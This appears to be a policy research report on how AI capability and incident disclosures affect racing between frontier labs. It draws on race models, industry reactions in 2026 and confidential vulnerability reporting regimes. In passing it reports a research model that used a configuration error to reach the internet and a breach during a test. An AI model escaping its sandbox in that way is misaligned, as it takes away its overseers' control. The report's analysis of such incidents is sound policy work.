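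More competitors usually increase the risk. With five bitter rivals instead of two, still at μ = 4, the risk rises to 20% with no knowledge, 33% with private knowledge and 45% with public knowledge. But with private knowledge, more competitors can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal. At μ = 8, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 1.6% with five, because it is unlikely that all five will be weak.

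In both cases the teams are safest when they know nothing, but no disclosure law could bring that about. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now test their models before release, so they know a good deal about their own capability. Legislators must choose between keeping that knowledge private and making it public, and neither is always safer in the model.

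### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

The most capable team always wins the race in this model, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption, because luck also affects who makes a discovery first. Their model has two states instead of n teams. Each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety, as before, and state 1 wins with probability

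exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The number m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how reliably a small lead in performance turns into victory. At m = 0, the winner is random. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes the two-team version of Armstrong's.

Decisiveness matters most when two states know they are equal. Lowering safety by ε then raises a state's chance of winning by m × ε/4. Each extra win is worth e × s, but the state loses ε/2 because it would have won half the time anyway. The two states therefore settle on a safety level of 2/(m × e), capped at 1. The last column of this table applies that formula at e = 0.9.

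| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety chosen by two states that know they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 1 |
| 6 | 64.6% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.04 |

At m = 1, a state that gave up a tenth of its safety would raise its chance of winning by only 2.5 percentage points, so neither state takes any risk. At m = 50, the same reduction would almost guarantee a win, and both states give up nearly all their safety.

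Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard sees little point in taking risks, but states that discover they are close together cut their precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main illustration, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous when m is below 6, and public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above 6. Neither is dangerous when m is close to 0.

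When capabilities are public, the danger comes from near-ties, where a small cut in safety has the most effect on the result. A little randomness therefore quickly makes cutting corners less attractive. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mostly from states that know they are weak, and their choices change more slowly as m falls.

Even above m = 6, public knowledge may add little risk. As m grows without limit at the same values of μ and e, the risk under Armstrong's formulas approaches about 49.5% whether knowledge is private or public. But the increase can also be large. For the two bitter rivals at μ = 4, public knowledge raised the risk from 8.3% to 22.9%.

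In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that "there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". Applying this to AI requires knowing m, the decisiveness of the race, which they concede is hard to measure. They expect m to be low early in a technology's development and higher when developers are improving a working design. Frontier AI could fit either description, because companies can partly predict what more computing power will achieve, but a new training method can still change the order of the leading companies. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

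In Armstrong's version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions count, for up to half of the total, and find that the risk grows with the loser's share whatever the states know. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. When neither state knows any capabilities and e = 0.9, their formula implies that equal shares reduce safety to 55% of its level in Armstrong's version, unless safety was already at the maximum. Weak states do become somewhat more careful, since their precautions now matter even if they lose, but not enough to offset the other reductions.

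This version is closer to frontier AI because a developer can cause an accident without winning the race. The breach of Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test. In this version, developers also have a reason to share safety methods with rivals, including those they expect to beat.

Disclosure can calm a race only if rivals believe it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted in 1957 about missiles his country did not have. The United States then built its own missiles faster.

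### Warnings that look like tactics

A company that warns its rivals of a danger may also benefit if they slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem using two hypothetical AI laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory must decide whether to start an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

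The paper finds that fear of losing their place in the race may lead laboratories to require so much evidence before acting that even a compelling warning does not get them to act together. It calls this a hysteresis trap. It also finds that a laboratory that discloses selectively, to make a danger look worse, can undermine trust in the evidence that laboratories share.

An example with invented numbers shows how suspicion weakens a warning. A company thinks there is a 20% chance that a training method is dangerous. Its rival's test raises an alarm 90% of the time if the method is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. If the company trusts its rival to report the result honestly, an alarm raises its estimate to 69%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival would announce an alarm whatever the test found, its estimate rises only to 30%. At 30%, a company that acts only on dangers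 it considers more likely than not would ignore the warning.

If the company can run an equally good test of its own, with independent errors, a second alarm would raise its estimate from 30% to about 80%. The possibility of such a check also discourages the rival from exaggerating, since it could be caught. The ICML paper similarly concludes that a warning is most credible when the rivals who receive it are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves.

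A mandatory report that states only that a model has passed a danger threshold may therefore not persuade a competitor to do anything. The competitor would need to know how the developer tested the model, and it would need a similar model to repeat the test. But Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect companies with similar models to cut their precautions when they learn how close they are to their rivals.

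A rival might also believe a warning and still not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which coming second is worth almost nothing. A limited disaster may persuade everyone that the danger is greater than they thought, but each competitor still has the same reason to get there first. Depending on how a competitor compares itself with its rival, it may even speed up. In this model, a disaster slows the race only if it leads to a change in what competitors stand to gain or lose, such as legal liability for the harm, and an incident report alone does not make that change.

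### How well the models fit mandatory reports

In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others' choices. Real developers publish reports repeatedly and can react to them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each stop developing at any time but cannot restart. If each company sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, the race always ends at or before a definite point. If they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster, because a company that stopped first would fall behind long before its rival noticed and stopped too.

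Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always help when companies suspect that the rival may never stop. In one numerical example, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. Time is measured in units of the average wait for a disaster if the race continues. When the news takes more than about 2.3 units on average to arrive, the companies might both stop at once or might race on. When it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, neither stops, because each would rather wait to see whether the other has. When it takes less than 0.56 units, each does better to stop first, because a rational rival would soon follow.

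Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) concludes in *Import AI 468* that any slowdown would depend on companies sharing information about their progress and on tools to verify it. The result supports him only if the information arrives quickly or the companies already trust one another. The result also concerns news that a rival has stopped, which the state laws do not require anyone to report.

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) more closely matches the timing of the public reports. Two companies can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. Each company keeps its newest AI models private for a fixed time, and its rival learns how capable they are only when they are released.

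Suppose two companies have agreed to go no faster than safety research, which advances at half their top speed. If models stay private for six months, a company that secretly goes at top speed can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but the lead remains. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies can't sustain restraint if the risk of disaster is low, but can sustain it if the risk is high, however long models stay private. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, perhaps through evaluators who work inside the company.

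The American state laws do little to shorten this delay, since they don't require developers to report publicly on a model before its release. This is hardly a drafting flaw, because the laws were written to inform the public and officials. But anyone who defends mandatory reports as a way to calm the race has to explain how rivals would learn about models that are still private.

The reports are also partial, whereas in the models publicity reveals a rival's exact capability. A summary of test results might show that a competitor is ahead without showing by how much. In Armstrong's model the size of the gap determines how careful the leader can be, but none of these papers analyses what happens when rivals know it only roughly. Neither Armstrong nor Emery-Xu covers a race in which only some competitors publish, such as one between a company under California's law and a secret government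 programme.

In the basic models, teams choose their precautions without seeing their rivals', but a safety framework discloses a company's precautions in advance. A company could use its framework to promise a level of care that it would otherwise abandon under pressure, provided that someone enforced the promise. A rival might also use the framework to estimate how much time the company will lose to testing.

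The two models also assume that capability is fixed before the race begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that such races are too short for a state to greatly increase its military budget. But an AI company that reads about a stronger rival can raise more money, buy more computing power or copy a method. The models therefore show how carefully rivals work but not whether the report makes them speed up, which is the other half of a race effect.

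By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies as choosing their own speed. In an illustrative calculation, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much they devote to research. If every laboratory instead published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the same pace as under the rule. This supports the proposals for sharing models and algorithms more than it supports mandatory reports, which would not help a rival catch up.

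The models also treat competitors as alike, apart from their capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly relax this assumption by letting some states mind a disaster less than others. In their model, a careful state takes fewer precautions when competing with a careless rival than with another careful one. Competitors may also be more hostile to some rivals than to others. An American company might accept second place behind another American company more readily than behind a Chinese one, but both rivals can read its public reports.

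Without a regulator, the risk for two bitter rivals with public capabilities was 22.9%. If a law forbids either team to go below a safety level of 0.8, the second team can no longer overtake the leader by giving up most of its precautions, so the leader can use its whole advantage in capability to be safer than the law requires. By the same reasoning as before, the risk falls to about 1%. With such a rule in force, it would matter much less whether the rivals could see each other's results.

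Nobody can measure or enforce safety that precisely, and the state laws leave each company to set its own standard. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider other interventions, including mergers between competitors, limits on their resources, ways for them to bind themselves, and a cautious public project that joins the race. They find that each can help in some circumstances. Giving every company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on the size of the market.

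## How rivals have responded to capability and incident disclosures

A disclosure can change a rival's behaviour only if the rival learns something new from it, and AI companies already know a lot about each other. When a developer releases a model, its competitors can buy access the same day, run their own tests and compare its scores on public benchmarks. Engineers who change employers know roughly how their old company was doing. Secrets also leak. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions to that model, mentions that Anthropic accidentally released over 500,000 lines of code from its programming tool in late March 2026, and that leaked documents described a new class of models larger than its Opus series. Mint's *The next AI race won't be about the smartest model* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told employees that an unreleased model had caught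 up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

A transparency report released with a new model therefore adds little to what competitors could learn by using the model. The main exception is what the model can do with fewer safeguards, which most customers cannot test. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has verified. A competitor that can buy only Fable would learn something from published tests of Mythos.

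Rivals would learn much more from reports on models that a company keeps internal than from reports on released ones, because they can't test internal models themselves. A Chinese article translated by ChinaTalk argues that once companies stop selling their best models, trailing developers will no longer be able to distil them (train their own models on the outputs) and will struggle even to learn how they work. But under American state laws, only officials receive the summaries about internal models, so the mandatory reports that rivals can read mostly describe models they can already buy.

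Without such reports, outsiders can badly misjudge how far apart two companies are. In April 2026, Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a model with comparable hacking ability. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told Axios that competitors would need six to 18 months. OpenAI had a model nearly as strong within a month.

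### OpenAI and Google after the Mythos announcement

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. By early May the British government's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

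OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, too soon after the announcement to have developed the model's capabilities in response. OpenAI could have moved the release forward or cut some tests because of the announcement, but only its internal schedule would show whether it did.

On the day of the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos for a small group of companies. Two days later it corrected a follow-up story, Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The corrected version says OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for selected partners, separate from its next model, and that the next model's hacking ability was unclear. That model was GPT-5.5. The reports therefore show OpenAI already had plans for restricted cybersecurity tools, but they are weaker evidence that it knew it was about to match Mythos.

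OpenAI's plans for restricted access were already months old. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, announced a programme that would give extra capabilities to people who defend computer systems. It also reported that the scores of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, and that the company was planning as though each new model might reach its "High" danger level. OpenAI began the programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026, with $10 million in credits for defenders, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

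A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the expansion as preparation for OpenAI's own stronger models. OpenAI also contrasted its approach with that of Anthropic, which had given access to about 40 organisations. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Mythos may have influenced when OpenAI expanded the programme and how it promoted the expansion, and perhaps how many people it admitted. Wider access could help defenders or increase misuse, so the expansion alone does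 not show that OpenAI became less careful.

Google was both a rival and a business partner of Anthropic. On 7 April it began offering Mythos to selected cloud customers (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview*), and it joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Google executives at first argued for using general-purpose models in security work (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*). But on 21 July the company introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model that it initially limited to governments and selected partners (Axios, 2026, *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models*).

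Google said the limits would give defenders a head start, while CNBC saw the release as a chance for Google to catch up with Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). Both could be true, because a company can copy a rival's precaution and compete for its customers with the same product. Google's published comparison used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Mythos, so it did not show how far Google had caught up.

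### How governments and Chinese developers reacted

The American government's response to Mythos was faster and easier to trace. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) notes that many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Anthropic had been briefing federal agencies privately, so officials might have acted in much the same way even if it had published nothing.

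By early May the White House was considering safety tests for new models, having dropped the previous administration's requirements on its first day in office. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with one of the plans, one of whom said work on it had begun before Mythos. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

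President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. According to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse et al., 2026), the White House withdrew a draft with a 90-day period after David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, objected. The order also sets up classified tests of models' hacking ability, whose results rivals would not see.

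Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order included foreign nationals inside the United States, and that Anthropic shut off the models for everybody. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). This reaction was much harsher than any company's, and it may make developers more reluctant to advertise dangerous capabilities.

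In China, the commentators whose reactions ChinaTalk collected mostly believed Anthropic's claims. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried more about being excluded from Glasswing than about the announcement. American companies could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in software that Chinese banks and power companies also run, while Chinese security firms had neither the model nor the list of flaws. Sharing the list more widely would have eased that concern but also helped attackers.

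Chinese developers soon treated Mythos as a target. In June, Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang predicted that a Chinese model would match it before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* summarises a press report in which security researchers said that a Z.ai model released that month already matched American models at finding software bugs, though it lagged in other tasks. By August, ByteDance was reportedly developing a rival to Mythos, according to Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026).

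These are the clearest signs of a competitive response to a capability disclosure in 2026. But Chinese companies were trying to match American ones long before April, and Tang's prediction does not show that he changed Z.ai's plans. There is also no evidence that Chinese companies tested their models less. ChinaTalk saw no sign of close official scrutiny before the July release of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, but the same had been true of an earlier Z.ai model.

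In July Reuters reported that Chinese officials might also restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report that officials feared Mythos could be used as a weapon and were preparing sanctions in case Washington acted first. A single announcement could thus have encouraged Chinese companies to catch up and officials to restrict what those companies released.

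Anthropic made this announcement voluntarily, so it is limited evidence about mandatory reports. One Chinese commentator thought calling a model too strong to release reflected real concern about safety but also helped Anthropic set a high price. Rivals have reason to discount claims that help sell a product. Companies under a legal duty to report must cover weak models as well as strong ones, so rivals can infer less from a report's existence and have to look at the results.

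### The summer's incidents and the calls to slow down

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes a company post saying that OpenAI had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

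OpenAI paused training because of its own accident and signs that its next model might be more dangerous, so the pause does not show how companies respond to a rival's disclosure. Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer, but its own models had been involved in incidents too. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started after the breach to develop shared security standards for AI agents, may be a better example. More than 100 organisations joined, including Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026). It is unknown whether any of them changed how they test their models.

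In September the argument turned to the pace of the whole industry. Employees called for restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that companies give outside evaluators much the same access as their own staff and agree on shared safety standards, and that countries work together on how fast AI advances. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

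TecnoAndroid's *GPT-6 Sol e Luna* traces Amodei's appeal to the year's incidents at several companies and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. If that account is right, disclosures about accidents helped persuade competitors to make a joint commitment, the kind of beneficial race effect supporters of publication hope for. Altman's promise is the best evidence, since he was publicly responding to a specific step by a rival. President Trump dismissed the warnings as hoaxes and said slowing down would help China.

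Rivals' response was less clear when OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, the level above High. OpenAI had warned in August that the model might be that dangerous, and released it in early September. No rival appears to have publicly linked a change in its testing or release plans to the statement. Amodei's essay followed within weeks, but the incidents and Coxon's resignation came in the same period, so the rating's own influence is hard to isolate.

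OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The companies kept releasing models throughout.

| Period in 2026 | Pauses and calls for caution | Releases |
|---|---|---|
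| Early to mid-September | Amodei calls for a slower pace; three rival leaders endorse him | GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 to 30 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Grok 4.7; Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5; GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| October | OpenAI resumes training | Gemini 4 Argon; Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 to 18 November | None announced by these companies | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol; Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon |

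Releases follow training only loosely, because a company can sell a model it finished earlier or a cheaper version of one already on sale. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Sol and Luna while its most advanced training was paused.

Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year. That is two a week in those six weeks, up from about 0.8 a week earlier in the year. Because a small, cheap model counts as much as a new flagship, the increase doesn't necessarily mean the race is speeding up. Sullivan's *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026) looks only at flagships. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days from July to late September, while OpenAI's interval grew from 46 to 51 days. Many of these releases were repackaged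 versions, and the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either company.

Companies had other reasons to hurry. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot released cheaper competitors within eight days in July, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. An analyst told Sullivan that companies also time releases to keep customers and shape investors' expectations. With these pressures also affecting release dates, the effect of a safety disclosure would be hard to detect unless it was large.

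According to El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training curves in November and asked competitors to adopt a common measure of progress, so that they could slow down before models became too dangerous. The account needs confirmation, but if it is accurate, the disclosure will test whether rivals use information about a leader's progress to coordinate or to catch up.

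### The German bomb and the missile gap

Historians know much more about two earlier races, because they can read the files of both sides. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a uranium bomb. Fear of a German lead later drew many scientists into the Manhattan Project. But the German army concluded in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German research continued only on a small scale. The Allies found good evidence of this only in November 1944, when an intelligence mission captured physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

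The American project continued after Germany gave up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he heard the news, and he is usually described as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. By then the project had most of its factories, and the war with Japan gave it another purpose. Better information about the German program in 1942 might have had more effect, but Germany had no reason to publish it, and the Allies would have had little reason to believe a German announcement.

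Secrecy can also backfire, as Bostrom has warned. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Fears of a missile gap began after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. American intelligence had little evidence apart from such tests and Khrushchev's boasts. In 1958 it estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Photographs from spy planes gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt the gap, but he did not publish them, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was probably still too high.

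The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, who was defence secretary during most of that build-up, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. He had an interest in blaming the intelligence, and pressure from Congress and the Air Force also contributed to the build-up. But the case shows that secrecy about a weak rival can be as dangerous as news of a strong one, and that what a government knows privately may not calm a public debate.

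In October 1961, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric publicly and accurately described how far ahead of the Soviet Union the United States was in nuclear weapons. Some historians believe this disclosure contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year, as a quick way to make up for Soviet weakness.

Mandatory reports are more like the satellite photographs than like Khrushchev's boasts, because the law punishes false statements about catastrophic risk. But American companies' reports cannot correct exaggerated fears about China. According to ChinaTalk, nobody has a confident estimate of how much AI computing power China has, so Americans could overestimate it as they overestimated Soviet missiles in 1958. Governments also built missiles mainly to deter each other, whereas AI companies need customers. Companies would still face commercial pressure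 to release models even if they knew exactly how advanced their rivals were.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful record would be a dated history of each model: when the company finished training it, when safety tests began and ended, how many hours staff spent on them, and what release date the company had originally planned. Researchers could then check whether companies shortened testing or moved release dates forward after a rival's mandatory report. They would also need to look for improvements, since a careful company might spend longer testing its own monitoring after a rival reports that its monitoring missed some activity.

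The timing of transparency reports makes it harder to tell what rivals are responding to. Developers publish these reports at or before a release, so a competitor usually learns about the report and the new product at about the same time. If it then speeds up its own work, it may simply be afraid of losing customers to the product, rather than reacting to the report. Reports whose timing does not depend on a release would separate the two causes, and the yearly audit reports in Illinois will provide some.

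Researchers could also count how often companies weaken or strengthen the commitments in their published safety frameworks after a rival reports a strong model or an accident. This count would miss a company that had promised so little that it could shorten its tests without changing its framework.

A small effect would take a long time to detect because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose the length of testing typically varies by about 10 days from one model to the next, and a rival's report shortens it by 3 days on average. To measure that average with a standard error of 1.5 days, researchers would need about 44 comparable releases ((10/1.5)² ≈ 44). The four largest American companies released that many models over most of 2026, but only a few were new flagships. A handful of cases would be enough to detect a much larger effect, such as a company cutting its tests from six weeks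 to two after each rival's report, if somebody recorded the dates.

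## Whether regulators can protect and use confidential reports

Confidential reporting to regulators is safer than publication only if regulators keep the reports secret, and it is useful only if they act on them. AI incident reporting is too new to provide much evidence on either point, so most of the evidence comes from older rules about software flaws and from a 2026 breach in Australia.

### Why a store of weaknesses attracts intruders

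A breach at a regulator may expose the weaknesses of a whole industry rather than just one company. In January 2024, intruders got into an online tool run by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had copied anything, but warned the plants that they might have seen the files.

The government may also want to exploit the weaknesses itself. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so it could use the flaw for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's attack code and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a patch. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the code to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

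The agency had not learned of that flaw from a mandatory report, but a reporting rule could give a spy agency a steady supply of new ones. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), that supply matters because companies patch their products quickly, so a store of flaws soon becomes useless unless somebody keeps adding to it.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a software flaw within 48 hours of discovering it, usually before a patch exists. The rule covers products they make or use. Regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company failed to report a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program. Researchers may not publish code that exploits a flaw, and may not describe the flaw before a patch is ready unless they coordinate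 with the product's owner and the ministry.

Many Western security teams would accept some of these restrictions. The concern is who else sees the reports. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team, which runs a database for partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that the partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Another is a military contractor linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

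The evidence that spies can see the reports is stronger than the evidence that they use them. Microsoft found in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and named the rule as a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that this finding rests on less than a year of data. Earlier research had indicated that the intelligence service held back critical flaws from a database it ran so that they could be used in attacks, but that research dates from 2017, before the rule existed.

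By Cary and Del Rosso's count, the intelligence service also receives at least 1,955 flaws a year from 151 security companies, and at least 141 of these are critical. An attack that uses an unknown flaw could therefore draw on mandatory reports, on these security companies, or on the service's own research. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states without qualification that the service exploits flaws submitted to the government. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked documents in which a Chinese hacking contest appears to be a likely source of flaws for a ministry. It also quotes the Chinese foreign ministry, which says the rules are meant to prevent leaks and explicitly support reporting flaws to product makers, including foreign ones. None of these sources traces a particular flaw from a company's 48-hour report to an attack.

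The rule may also have left defenders with less information. The emergency team published fewer flaws in its database after the rule took effect, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems. Cary and Del Rosso think the team was probably waiting for patches.

### Europe's 24-hour rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a shorter deadline but covers far fewer flaws. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to report a flaw only if they have reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting it. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that this rule excludes previously unknown flaws that nobody has exploited. Makers must also report severe security incidents.

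| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Any flaw they discover | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents |
| Deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| Final report | Not part of the 48-hour duty | 14 days after a fix is available; for incidents, a month after the fuller notice |
| First recipients | The industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
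| Later recipients | The police ministry, the national emergency team and its partners | Response teams in other countries where the product is sold |
| Before a patch exists | Researchers may publish only in coordination with the owner and the ministry | The maker must tell affected users |

In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter. They warned that many government agencies would soon share a constantly updated list of unpatched flaws, that criminals and foreign spies would try to steal it, and that governments might use it for surveillance. The experts wanted makers to report a flaw only once it had a remedy, and they wanted a ban on using the reports for spying or attacks.

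Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but limited who sees the details. In exceptional circumstances, a maker can restrict ENISA to partial information until the national team releases the rest, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A national team may also delay forwarding a report to other countries for good security reasons. The European Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

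The first reports also contain little detail, which weakens the objection. A 24-hour warning about a flaw need only name the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available. The 72-hour notice adds general information about the product, a first assessment and any steps that users can take. At least one attacker already knows each reported flaw. But someone who stole the reports would still learn which products to examine, and that is more useful now that AI models can work out the rest.

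The experts' worry about the number of agencies is harder to dismiss. Suppose each holder of the reports has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others. With 28 holders, which is ENISA and one team in each of the 27 member states, the yearly chance of at least one break-in is 43%. Fast repairs reduce the risk from any single flaw. If makers fix it within two weeks, the chance of a break-in during that time is only about 2%, even with 28 holders. These figures are invented, and they understate the risk from a skilled spy who stays hidden in one agency's system for months and reads each report as it arrives.

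### Which AI details would be costly to lose

AI regulators do not yet hold much information that an attacker could use. If companies file only the brief minimum that California requires, someone who stole every incident report would learn little about how to carry out an attack.

The quarterly summaries about internal models are more sensitive, mainly because a competitor could learn from a leaked score how far behind it is. California's law (text on CounselStack) requires the office that receives the summaries to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

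The most harmful leaks would be of material that the state laws do not require companies to file. Prompts that defeat a safeguard would help attackers until the developer fixed the weakness. Details of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief, and a new training method would help a rival or a foreign government. Unlike software flaws, which lose their value over time, instructions for making a pathogen or a trick that works on an open-weight model would stay dangerous indefinitely, so a store of them would become a more attractive target every year.

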